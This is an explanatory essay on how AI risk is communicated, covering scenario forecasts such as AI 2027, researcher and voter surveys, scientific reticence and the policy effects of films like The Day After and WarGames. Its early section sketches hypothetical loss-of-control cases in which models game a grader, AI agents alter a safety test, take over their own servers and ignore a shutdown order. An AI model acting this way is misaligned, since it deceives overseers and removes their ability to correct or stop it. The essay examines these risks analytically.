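# How experts communicate AI risk to the public and policymakers, and whether concrete scenario forecasts help

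## What counts as an expert warning, a forecast and a scenario

AI risk communication means telling voters, journalists and officials how AI could do harm, how likely that harm is and what to do about it. Some of it concerns immediate harms, which AI already causes or is about to cause, such as bias, fraud, misinformation, job loss and harm to children. The rest concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. People who worry about existential risk mostly have in mind superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. They have to describe an unprecedented event to people with other concerns. Some have used a single sentence, others have written long scientific reports, and one small team wrote AI 2027, a month-by-month story offered as a serious guess about the future.

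All of these are expert warnings under a broad definition: any public statement that AI could cause serious harm, made by someone with relevant knowledge. What the author has claimed, and what would prove it wrong, depends on the form of the warning.

### One risk in five forms

One example of an AI risk is loss of control, in which people build an advanced AI system that acts against their wishes and they can no longer correct it or switch it off.

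An author can put this as an abstract argument that a capable system will tend to resist shutdown whatever its goal, because it can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, and that people cannot count on outwitting something much cleverer than they are. The author is then committed to the premises and to the step from them to the conclusion. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes an argument of this type, which *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) sets out premise by premise. Yampolskiy holds that to guarantee safety permanently, engineers would have to write the most complex software ever made and keep it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. He adds that nobody has done that with any complex program, and that a catastrophe of this kind allows no second attempt. An opponent has to refute one of those premises and cannot wait for events to disprove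 the argument, because it gives no date. Yann LeCun, another computer scientist and a prominent optimist, in effect disputes the last premise, arguing that past breakthroughs have always brought countermeasures and that advances in AI spread too fast for any single actor to keep a decisive lead.

A forecast is a statement about the future with a date or a probability, which others can later score. An example is a 10% chance that humans permanently lose control of an AI system before 2050. The usual score is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. A forecast of 10% scores 0.01 if the event does not happen and 0.81 if it does. A single score proves little, since events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten, but the average over many forecasts helps distinguish skill from luck. There is no such average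 for human extinction, and nobody would be left to score the forecast if it happened. Readers have to judge the probability by the forecaster's record on smaller questions, or by the reasoning behind it, which the number alone does not show.

A threat model explains how harm would come about, without telling a full story or giving dates. In a threat model for loss of control, a company might train a model by rewarding work that an automatic grader scores highly. The model learns to produce what the grader rewards, which is not quite the same as doing the work. The company then has the model write and check the training code for its successor. The successor inherits the habit, and the staff, who by now rely on AI to check AI, stop noticing. Each step is a claim about causes, and researchers can test some of these claims well before any disaster. If one is false, disaster won't happen in this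 way, but it may still happen in others. Threat models are useful partly because people tend to leave out this reasoning when they talk. In the podcast interviews that Koçak and colleagues analysed, speakers left about a third of their causal premises unstated, compared with about 5% of their forecasts.

A scenario forecast is a detailed, dated story of how events could unfold, offered as a serious guess. For the same risk, such a story might begin in March 2028, when a laboratory hands its training runs to a team of AI agents. In August an engineer finds that the agents have altered a safety test, and the managers, two months ahead of a competitor, repair the test and carry on. By the following spring the agents administer the servers they run on, and an order to shut them down has no effect. The author of this story is making claims about the mechanism, the order of events, the timing and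 how managers behave under pressure, and any of these can be wrong. A story with ten steps, each 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, has about an 11% chance of coming true in full (0.8 to the tenth power). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher who co-wrote AI 2027, accepts this in an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*. He calls AI 2027 a best guess on a branching tree of possible futures and puts the chance of literally that scenario at "extremely small". Readers who want to grade a scenario forecast therefore have to ask which parts came true. A story that gets the mechanism right but the year wrong has plainly failed less badly than the reverse, though author and critic can still disagree about which parts mattered.

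A recommendation states what a government, company or person should do, rather than describing the risk. An example is that governments should forbid companies to let AI systems run AI research unless a person approves each step. Someone who recommends this is also claiming that the rule would work and that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. A reader can accept the 10% estimate and still reject the rule, because it could turn out badly even if the danger is real, for instance if people approve steps without checking them or the research moves abroad. The rule could also turn out well even if its proponent overrated the danger, if the approvals happened to catch ordinary mistakes.

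Real documents mix these forms. The 2023 extinction statement, reproduced in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". It is worded as a recommendation but gives no specific action, mechanism, date or probability.

### Forecasts, fiction and scenario sets

Scenario forecasts look like science fiction, and even the people who write them have had trouble keeping the two apart. Kokotajlo recalls a workshop at AI Impacts, a small research group, where the participants all had to write short stories about the future of AI. Some began in the present and attached dates to events, while many others invented a character and described a day in that person's life in 2035. Kokotajlo says that most fiction writers aim to entertain or to prove a point, while scenario forecasters aim to get the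 future right. Readers cannot see a writer's purpose, and good prose makes it harder to tell a forecast from fiction. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote AI 2027 several times to make it more engaging, although Kokotajlo says the events remained the team's best guess. Readers can check whether the writers have said publicly that they intend the scenario as a forecast, and whether they have given dates that others can hold them to.

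A scenario set, unlike a scenario forecast, consists of several contrasting futures written together to test plans, usually without a claim about which is most likely. A ministry might write one future in which AI progress stalls, one in which a single company pulls far ahead and one in which powerful models are free to everybody, and then check whether its plans would work in all of them. A scenario forecast can fairly be criticized for not coming true, but a scenario set is expected to include futures that don't happen. The set fails if the actual future resembles none of them.

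### Who counts as an expert

Several kinds of people speak with authority about AI risk, and they know different things. Academic machine-learning researchers study how systems learn, and surveys of AI researchers collect their opinions. Staff at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic see models before release and know things outsiders do not, but they are paid by the firms whose products they judge. AI safety researchers study how systems go wrong and how to keep them under control. Many of them entered the field because they were already worried, so the level of worry among them may partly reflect who chose to join. Forecasters have practice in putting numbers on uncertain events, and often a scored record, but may not know much about the technology. Social scientists study how firms, voters and institutions respond to change. Sceptics, who share a conclusion rather than a profession, are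 found in all of these groups.

The rationalist community, the network of writers and readers around the website LessWrong and related blogs, doesn't fit neatly under any of these headings. It discussed AI catastrophe years before most academics did. Kokotajlo published an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, on LessWrong in 2021.

Specialists do not agree on which AI risks are most worrying. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a method for collecting the judgements of an expert panel, with 272 experts from around the world. Each expert picked the three kinds of AI risk, from a list of 24, that most concerned them for the years 2025 to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, picked by 26.8% of them, followed by concentration of power at 23.5%. If everyone had picked at random, each risk would have been chosen by about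 12.5%. The experts also rated how severe the risks were, but only for risks within their own expertise. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth among the whole panel's concerns but twentieth in severity. The study suggests that a risk may seem more serious to experts outside the field than to those who work on it, or that the experts cared about something the severity scale did not capture.

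People who build AI are experts on only part of what it will do, though the public tends to treat them as authorities on all of it. Someone who trains models knows how performance improves with more data and computing power, but that work doesn't show whether the resulting system will put accountants out of work, which depends on how quickly firms adopt it, what the courts allow and what customers will accept. AI 2027 drew on its team's detailed forecasts of computing power and the speed of AI progress, but for the politics the team asked think-tank staff and congressional aides, whose collective answer Kokotajlo sums up as "nobody knows". Kokotajlo recalls that an early draft had SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, becoming law, which did not happen. Likewise, an economist who knows exactly how offices adopted computers may badly misjudge what a model will be able to do in two years.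 Assessing the risk of loss of control takes both kinds of knowledge, because it depends on whether a system would resist correction, which is a technical question, and whether its owners would notice and stop in time, which is a question about companies.

Technical people also disagree about the future of AI. Koçak and colleagues used language models to extract 209 conclusions about existential risk, with the premises behind them, from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. The optimists and pessimists differed mainly over causes and forecasts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today, but they disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether society could recover from a failure. One podcast's guests are not a random sample of experts, and the arguments they make in public may differ from the reasons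 that persuaded them. Still, if the pattern holds more widely, showing either side another demonstration of what current systems can do will do little to resolve the disagreement.

Some advocates of responsible AI development think the focus on existential risk diverts attention from nearer problems such as misinformation and disruption to jobs. The distraction hypothesis is the claim that talk of extinction makes people less concerned about immediate harms. Researchers can test this on audiences without settling whether AI could cause extinction.

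### Agreeing that AI is dangerous, and ranking it low

Framing means presenting the same subject so that some aspects stand out. In September 2026, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The pollsters also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity (52%) or autonomous AI agents doing the harm (33%). A campaigner could present the danger as criminals and hostile states using AI or as machines slipping out of control, and the first version would be closer to what most people already fear. The poll can't establish whether that version would also change more minds, because Quinnipiac offered both options to everybody. A framing experiment shows each version to a different random group and compares the answers afterwards.

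Salience is how highly people rank an issue against others, as distinct from what they think of it when asked. According to *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), an issue's importance in policymaking depends partly on how highly the public ranks it, and AI ranks low even though most people favour strong regulation. The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June 2026 for *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). It found that 27% thought human extinction because of AI was likely, and 6% put AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters polled, left AI out of their top two.

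A voter can believe that AI may kill everyone but think that this will not happen soon or that no politician could prevent it, and so still rank AI last on a list of concerns topped by rent and food prices. The magazine's analysts suggested that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see its effects in their own lives.

The size of the gap depends a lot on the question asked. In an October 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a polling partnership, 35% of respondents included AI among the issues most important to their vote, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). That is far higher than 6%, but these respondents could name many issues, and 85% of them named the economy. The importance people give AI also changes over time. The polling firm Blue Rose Research ranked AI 29th of 39 issues but found that it had risen more in importance over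 the past year than any of the others, Gizmodo reported.

### Three questions for every case

A one-sentence statement, a book and a film are hard to compare, so it helps to ask the same three questions about each. The first is who spoke and in what form. A laboratory head who gives a probability and a novelist who gives a date are making different claims with different authority, even if a newspaper prints them side by side.

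People can read a warning, agree with it in a survey, rank the issue higher than before, or act by writing to a legislator or changing their vote. Evidence that people did one of these is weak evidence that they did the next, as the gap between 27% and 6% suggests. A million people may read a warning without ranking the issue any higher.

Sun divides critics of AI 2027 into those who dispute its predictions and those who object to scenario forecasting as a medium, whatever it predicts. A person can hold one objection without the other. Sun, for example, doubts many of the predictions but likes the format.

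## Why many AI researchers stayed out of the public debate

For roughly two decades, most of the writing about how AI could end humanity came from outside academic AI research. Novels and films had long been telling stories about rebellious machines, and in the 1990s and early 2000s people discussed the subject on mailing lists such as Extropians and SL4. There, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer who became the best-known figure of the rationalist community, worked out many of the arguments still in use. He founded LessWrong in 2009. Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who had posted on the same lists, reached a much wider readership in 2014 with the book *Superintelligence*.

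A few AI researchers spoke publicly about the risk. Alan Turing warned in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some point, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, was raising the problem in public by 2014. Most of their colleagues said little, though many gave an opinion when asked. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) cites a 2016 survey of AI researchers in which the median respondent saw a 5% chance of a long-run outcome described as "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", assuming machines one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. Forty-eight per cent wanted society to give higher priority to research on reducing AI's risks, and 12% wanted it to give lower priority.

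AI researchers' public silence about a one in twenty chance of something like extinction is odd. Either something discouraged them from speaking, or they gave the number less weight than the people who quote it do.

### Failed promises and science fiction

In *Facing AI Extinction*, a comment piece that New Scientist published in April 2023, David Krueger blames the history and culture of the field. By 2012, he writes, several waves of excitement about AI had come to nothing, and most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence. They worked on narrower tasks, such as driving a car. When outsiders began to worry about extinction, researchers attributed the worry to ignorance and science fiction. Krueger had assumed that his colleagues had good reasons for their calm, but after ten years among them he concluded that many did not know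 the arguments they were rejecting. He adds that the worry is easy to dismiss because no safe experiment could settle whether a system would kill everyone.

Some evidence suggests that researchers look down on outsiders' fears. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 and asked 671 of them how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research. About 55% answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent".

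*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested whether researchers know the arguments. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. Of these, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea behind the argument that capable systems will resist shutdown. (The paper's abstract reports that only 21% had heard of the term, which does not match the detailed results.) A third knew equally little about the alignment problem, the difficulty of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The respondents who knew least about such ideas were the least concerned.

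This fits Krueger's account but doesn't prove it. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so the worry may have come before the knowledge. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single Cambridge fellowship. A person can also understand why a machine might resist shutdown without knowing the jargon. Respondents weren't simply complacent either, since 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so roughly a fifth or more must have agreed with both statements.

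### Why the worried wrote so few concrete stories

Even people who knew and believed the arguments about AI risk published few detailed accounts of how a catastrophe would happen. In 2021 a reader asked Paul Christiano why. Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had led alignment work at OpenAI, offered some guesses.

His first reason was that anything concrete is almost certainly wrong, so people doubt its usefulness and write something vaguer. Second, it is unclear what anyone would do with a concrete story. It might help many people a little, especially sceptics, but most researchers have a more specific plan for doing good that excites them more. Third, any detailed story that someone can write in a reasonable time will look obviously wrong to some reader with the right background. Publishing one is demoralizing if the writer expects that reader to point out the mistake and others to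 treat it as evidence against the writer's whole view. Fourth, such stories are slow and difficult to write, which discourages people from trying. Finally, many of those keenest on futurism expected AI to advance so fast that there would be little to narrate, and they may have felt that most of it had already been said.

These are one person's guesses, and nobody seems to have tested them. The risk of making errors probably deters academics most. A scenario about losing control of AI has to cover chip supply, company law, military planning and office politics, and no author is a specialist in all of these. A professor's published mistake about export controls is harder to correct than a blogger's, and colleagues will remember it. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario was an ordinary contribution on LessWrong, but it is hard to imagine a peer-reviewed journal publishing it.

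### Stigma, and how likely a disaster must be to deserve study

In spring 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, were planning a research centre at Cambridge to study existential risk. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, Price (2022) recalls telling Rees that people regarded some of the topics as "a bit flakey". Rees agreed and said this was why the project mattered. The founders decided to lend Cambridge's reputation to the neglected topics so that researchers could find out which deserved attention.

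Price calls the underlying problem a reputation trap. Scientists avoid a tainted subject because anyone who takes it seriously becomes tainted too. Those already working on it have lost their standing, so their evidence is ignored, however good it is. Price developed the idea from cold fusion, the claim that nuclear reactions can release useful energy at around room temperature, which most physicists rejected after 1989. Cold fusion is an awkward precedent for anyone hoping to see AI risk vindicated, and Price concedes that far more fringe ideas fail than succeed. He objects to the delay, because science usually sorts good ideas from bad eventually but may do so too late to prevent a catastrophe.

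In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), Price argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency doctors already work this way. They admit many patients who turn out to be healthy, because missing a heart attack is much worse than wasting a bed. Criminal courts, by contrast, put the burden of proof on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is a worse mistake than acquitting a guilty one. Price thinks that with extinction, the burden falls on whoever wants to set the concern aside.

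Price's main illustration is the space shuttle Challenger. The day before the launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied parts of the booster rockets, warned that rubber seals could fail in the cold. NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per ten million flights as a very crude upper bound on acceptable risk. A 5% chance of extinction is 500,000 times higher. A single flight is hardly comparable to the whole future of a technology, but the gap is so large that choosing a different benchmark would make little difference.

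The obvious worry is that the rule would forbid too much. A 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a crew of seven is an expected loss of 0.00007 lives per launch. With eight billion lives at stake, the chance of extinction from AI would have to be below about one in 100 trillion to keep the expected loss that low, and nobody can estimate probabilities that small. Philosophers call the general problem Pascal's mugging: if tiny probabilities count, anybody can block anything by describing a big enough disaster. Price answers that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny. He also considers the objection that these figures lack the hard evidence engineers have, and replies that there were no large trials of Challenger either, and that people who cannot avoid a choice have to work with rough judgements.

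Both replies rely on expert estimates like the 5% median, so they won't persuade someone who thinks respondents made those numbers up on the spot. Some of the rule's users would like it to establish more, but it only supports studying a danger. It doesn't show how a government should divide money between AI and pandemics, or whether a particular law would help. Price mainly uses the rule against a 2023 editorial in Nature, which urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and dismissed talk of existential risk as fearmongering. The rule is enough to answer that editorial, since the editors had not assembled the expertise to rule the danger out.

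### Erring on the side of least drama

Climate science offers a longer record of how specialists behave when their findings are frightening. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues compared forecasts by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, with what later happened. The panel's 2001 report had predicted that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Temperatures rose in line with forecasts or near the top of the range. The panel sometimes overestimated changes, mainly in its first report, but it more often underestimated them.

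Brysse and colleagues argue that scientists demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. They call this "erring on the side of least drama" and trace it to the value scientists place on restraint and their distrust of emotion. Ordinary fear of being wrong would not explain it, because that would discourage overestimates and underestimates alike. The researchers suspect that the tendency is stronger in groups. In its 2007 report, for example, the IPCC could not model how fast the polar ice sheets might break up, so its projected sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100 left out future changes in their flow. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates of up to two metres.

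Scientists have also seen others criticized for raising a false alarm. In February 1992 NASA warned that a major ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The chemistry was sound, but the late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. The Washington Times accused the agency of crying wolf for ideological reasons, and some scientists joined in the criticism. A NASA spokesman said there would be no further press release until the agency had "a complete story to tell". An Arctic ozone hole comparable to some of those over Antarctica did form in 2011.

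The climate scientist James Hansen described the same reluctance from experience in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007). During a court case, a lawyer for car manufacturers asked him to name a glaciologist who publicly agreed that the sea was likely to rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. He could not think of one on the spot, although specialists had expressed deep concern to him in conversation and by email.

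Other climate scientists doubt that the pattern exists. Gavin Schmidt (2019), in *The best case for worst case scenarios*, calls the examples "weak tea". He thinks they show that scientists prefer things they can calculate to things they can only describe, which is a different fault from timidity. He points to colleagues who made dramatic forecasts, such as the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice, and says that he and other critics attacked them because the forecasts had no basis in physics. He also notes that the thesis is hard to refute, since reticent scientists are unlikely to admit to being reticent. A fellow scientist, commenting as "stefan", replied that such bold forecasters are exceptions, that people who take bold positions risk ridicule and lost credibility, and that consensus reports drift towards whatever everybody can accept.

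There is much less evidence for AI, because nobody can compare forecasts of extinction with outcomes. Forecasts of progress are easier to check, and researchers do seem to have been too cautious in those. In the 2022 survey in the same series, they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. Grace and colleagues found that a year later the date had moved to 2047. That change may reflect the shock of ChatGPT more than a lasting habit of understatement. Unlike climate scientists, AI researchers also have a history of promising too much. If Krueger is right about the hype cycles, the embarrassing mistake in AI was to predict that machines would soon be very capable, and every warning about superintelligence starts with that prediction.

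### Worried about something else

All of this assumes that researchers were more worried than they let on. Perhaps most of them just think other problems are more pressing. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for this, using a survey from University College London (UCL). The team collected 43,325 AI papers posted online between January 2020 and February 2024 and found 165,226 authors. In June and July 2024, they emailed 99,516 of these authors, chosen at random. The response rate was 7.6%, counting everyone who began the questionnaire, and the team analysed 4,260 completed responses from more than 90 countries. About three-quarters of the respondents worked at universities or research organizations.

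Most of the researchers surveyed were optimistic about AI. About 87% thought its benefits outweigh or balance its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an earlier official survey. The survey team also asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the 3,718 replies by hand into about fifty categories, assigning up to three to each reply.

| Greatest worry | Share of replies |
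|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Human disempowerment | 1.0% |

More researchers named public misunderstanding of AI as their greatest worry than named existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal" technology, a phrase from computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

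The 3% figure doesn't show that experts disbelieve in the danger, though it has been cited on its own as proof that they do. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, wrote that it "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future systems. The last four rows of the table add up to 10.4%, about the same as malicious use. That sum is a high estimate of concern about existential risk, since one reply could fall into several categories and not everyone who mentions alignment has extinction in mind. Even so, existential risk can look like a fringe concern or one of the leading ones depending partly on how finely the coders divided it.

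Grace and colleagues had asked about extinction directly the year before. They invited everyone who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 15% took part. Different groups saw slightly different versions of a question about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% for two versions and 10% for a third, which specified that people would be unable to control the AI systems. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome about as bad as extinction. Yet 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Seventy per cent wanted society to give safety research a higher priority.

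O'Donovan and colleagues object that an organization focused on existential risk ran the 2023 survey, and that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had special access to the future. Grace and colleagues themselves warn that AI researchers are not skilled forecasters and that wording strongly affects the answers. Respondents' answers put an even chance of human-level AI 17 years away when they were asked for the year, but 34 years away when they were asked for the probability by particular years. The UCL survey was in English only, people with strong views may have been more likely to reply, and its answers date from mid-2024, which is old for a field that changes so quickly.

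The results are easier to reconcile than they may appear from the dispute. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about fraud, because fraud is happening now and a 5% chance is fairly low. In the 2023 survey, 54% called alignment a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. Voters similarly agree that extinction is possible but put AI far down their list of issues. By Price's rule, this ranking is a mistake, at least for those who mean the 5% literally. Many may not, since people don't necessarily believe a number they entered only because a form required one.

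### Who gains from sounding the alarm

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and entrepreneur who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, asks why others are so vocal about AI risk. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter in his newsletter, The Batch, Ng lists what people can gain from frightening the public. Large AI companies can push governments to burden their competitors with regulation, including those that give their models away. Founders can impress investors, since a technology powerful enough to destroy the world must be worth a lot. Alarm is also an easy way to get attention, and it lets companies and legislators present themselves as saviours. Ng says he has watched people start with mild warnings, enjoy the praise, become more extreme, and then feel bound to stay consistent with what they have said.

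Ng admits that it is hard to guess any particular person's motives and that arguments on the merits should count most. His own motives could be questioned too, since he invests in AI companies and champions open models, and would lose from heavy regulation. A motive for making a claim is also poor evidence that the claim is false. Still, his account helps to explain which warnings get publicity, because a journalist choosing between a scientist who predicts extinction and one who worries about badly documented training data will usually pick the first.

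Academic funders may reward caution. Hansen describes a "John Mercer effect", named after a scientist who warned in 1978 that the West Antarctic ice sheet could collapse. Colleagues who called Mercer alarmist seemed to gain authority from it, and Hansen believed that scientists who played down the dangers were more successful in getting grants. After Hansen's own 1981 paper on the likely effects of burning fossil fuels, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group. This is one person's recollection of climate science, and some funders have supported work on AI risk, including the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which paid for a project at the Cambridge centre. But if boldness helps people who need readers or investors, and caution helps those who need grants or tenure, the public will hear mostly from the first group, whatever researchers as a whole believe.

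### Comparing private answers with public silence

If stigma or professional caution kept researchers quiet, they should sound more worried in a survey, where colleagues can't see their answers, than in public. If they simply disagreed with the warnings, they should sound the same in both. The 2016 and 2023 figures suggest caution, since few people who gave extinction a 5% or 10% chance ever said so publicly. The UCL replies suggest disagreement, since respondents could have named extinction without consequences and hardly any did. The most likely explanation is that most researchers thought the danger was real but remote and had no strong urge to speak about it, while stigma and caution silenced a more worried minority whose size nobody has measured.

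Disagreement may have come partly from stigma. If a topic is disreputable, lecturers leave it out of courses and students don't read about it, so a generation of researchers can sincerely dismiss an argument they have never encountered. Krueger gives this kind of explanation and traces the stigma to the failed hype cycles. Field's results are compatible with it. A survey taken at a single moment cannot show whether people rejected the argument after considering it or adopted the view from others in their field. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people over years and record what they read and when they changed their minds. Christiano's reasons are compatible with any of these accounts, because they apply only to people who were already worried.

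The silence has partly ended, and prominent scientists and politicians now discuss extinction risk publicly. In early 2023, according to Krueger's article, the White House press secretary laughed at a question about whether AI could kill everyone. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, echoed the 2023 extinction statement. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025), in *AI going rogue?*, note that a year later Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent scientists behind such warnings, became chair of a working group on the European Union's code of practice for AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, has put the chance of extinction within three decades at 10% to 20%, according to The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?*.

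Hinton and Bengio are unusual, though, and so are the heads of AI companies. Their reputations could survive ridicule, and journalists would have called them anyway. When The Conversation asked five experts whether AI poses an existential risk, three said no. Five people are too few to measure opinion, but their answers show that the famous names don't speak for everybody. The public still rarely hears from the typical surveyed researcher, who puts the chance of extinction at about one in twenty, expects AI to do more good than harm, and worries most about how people will use it next year.

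## What fiction has done for views of technological danger

Novelists and film-makers depicted technological disasters long before most AI researchers were willing to discuss them. Admirers credit a few films with changing history, and researchers can check some of those claims against surveys, diaries and official papers. As with any other warning, claims that a film drew attention, changed beliefs or influenced policy each need separate evidence.

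### The Day After

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC showed The Day After, a television film about a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, set among farmers, students and doctors around Kansas City. Many who survive the missiles die of radiation sickness. Overpeck (2012), in *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’*, puts the audience at about 100 million. It was the most-watched television film up to that time, reaching 46% of American homes with a television and 62% of those watching anything at the time.

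Controversy before the broadcast drew part of that audience. Campaigners for a nuclear freeze (a halt to the build-up of nuclear weapons) shared bootleg copies and organized viewing parties. Conservatives accused ABC of propaganda, and one magazine publisher predicted "ignorant public hysteria". Some psychiatrists advised people not to watch alone. But some children wondered when the film would get scary, and the hotlines for distressed viewers received few calls.

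Both camps had expected the film to change viewers' minds about nuclear weapons, but it mostly didn't. In *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) telephoned random national samples before and after the film on the night it aired. Opinions about armaments and nuclear war stayed much the same. The researchers also looked at messages to the White House, Congress, ABC and anti-nuclear groups, and found no new movement. Support for President Reagan unexpectedly rose, although the film's director had meant to attack his policies. Support for a nuclear freeze had little room to grow, because as many as eight in ten Americans already favoured one by 1982.

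A second study, Schofield and Pavelchak's *Fallout From The Day After* (1989), found effects that questions about policy had missed. It surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. Nuclear war had become more salient, and people rated their chances of surviving one lower, wanted less to survive it, and had less faith that their own political actions could help prevent it. Even so, more of them intended to act against nuclear weapons, especially if they had seen the film. Many of the changes also appeared in people who had not watched, which the researchers attributed to the publicity. This makes the film's own effect hard to isolate, and other events may have contributed, such as the Soviet delegation's walkout from arms talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast.

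The two studies are compatible, because an issue can become more salient without people changing their opinions about it. Many people consider AI dangerous but rank it low among their concerns, so a film that only raised its salience might be quite useful. It would be less useful if it also convinced viewers that they could do nothing about the danger.

The film's reputation for changing policy rests mainly on one viewer, Reagan, who watched a tape at Camp David on 10 October. In that day's *Diary Entry*, Reagan (1983) called it "very effective" and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed". People who quote this often leave out his conclusion that the country must do all it can to have a deterrent and to see that there is never a nuclear war. Two days before the broadcast, in another *Diary Entry* (1983), he called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and described a plan to "take it over" by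 having Secretary of State George Shultz appear on ABC straight afterwards and present the film as a reason to continue with existing policy, which Shultz did.

Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, produced a "stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy". Overpeck finds no immediate effect on foreign policy. Reagan went ahead with new missiles in Europe and, Overpeck adds, drawing on Reagan's memoirs, sped up research on missile defence, which the freeze campaigners did not want. Reagan also had other reasons to be frightened. In early November the Soviet military had nearly mistaken a NATO exercise, Able Archer, for a real attack. In the diary entry about taking over the film, Reagan also mentioned a "most sobering" briefing on American plans for nuclear war and worried that Soviet leaders were paranoid about being attacked. According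 to Unredacted, the blog of the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, Reagan already abhorred nuclear weapons and the war scare chastened him. The film may have contributed to his later change of tone, but nobody can say how much, because so many causes pushed him the same way within a few weeks.

### WarGames and computer security

The case that *WarGames* changed policy is stronger. In the thriller, released in June 1983, a teenager dials into the computer of the North American air defence command and nearly starts a third world war. Kaplan (2016), in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, uses interviews and Reagan's papers to reconstruct what followed. Reagan saw the film the day after it opened. The following Wednesday, in a meeting about arms talks, he retold the plot to advisers and members of Congress and asked General John Vessey, the country's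 most senior military officer, whether this could really happen. Vessey returned a week later and told him that "the problem is much worse than you think". Fifteen months after asking the question, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on computer security.

Vessey could answer so quickly because specialists had known about the problem for years. Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation think tank, had warned in 1967 that outsiders could break into networked computers, but hardly anyone had listened. When the screenwriters asked Ware in the early 1980s whether their plot was plausible, he told them that some officers left a port open so they could work from home at weekends, and anyone who dialled the right number could get in. Ware's friend Donald Latham, a Pentagon official, prepared Vessey's answer and was the directive's main author. By Kaplan's account, the film brought Ware's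 concerns to senior policymakers for the first time.

Kaplan may give the film too much credit. The released text of the directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), contains no reference to the film, though one would hardly expect any. Stronger evidence is that the directive replaced most of an earlier one on protecting telecommunications and ordered agencies to continue work already begun under it. An apparent draft in an intelligence archive, the CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), is dated 1 September 1983, less than three months after Reagan's question. Officials may have moved that fast because the president had asked, or because they already had plans. The directive gave a central role to the National Security Agency, which the law barred from spying on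 Americans, and Congress soon passed a law to override that part of the policy.

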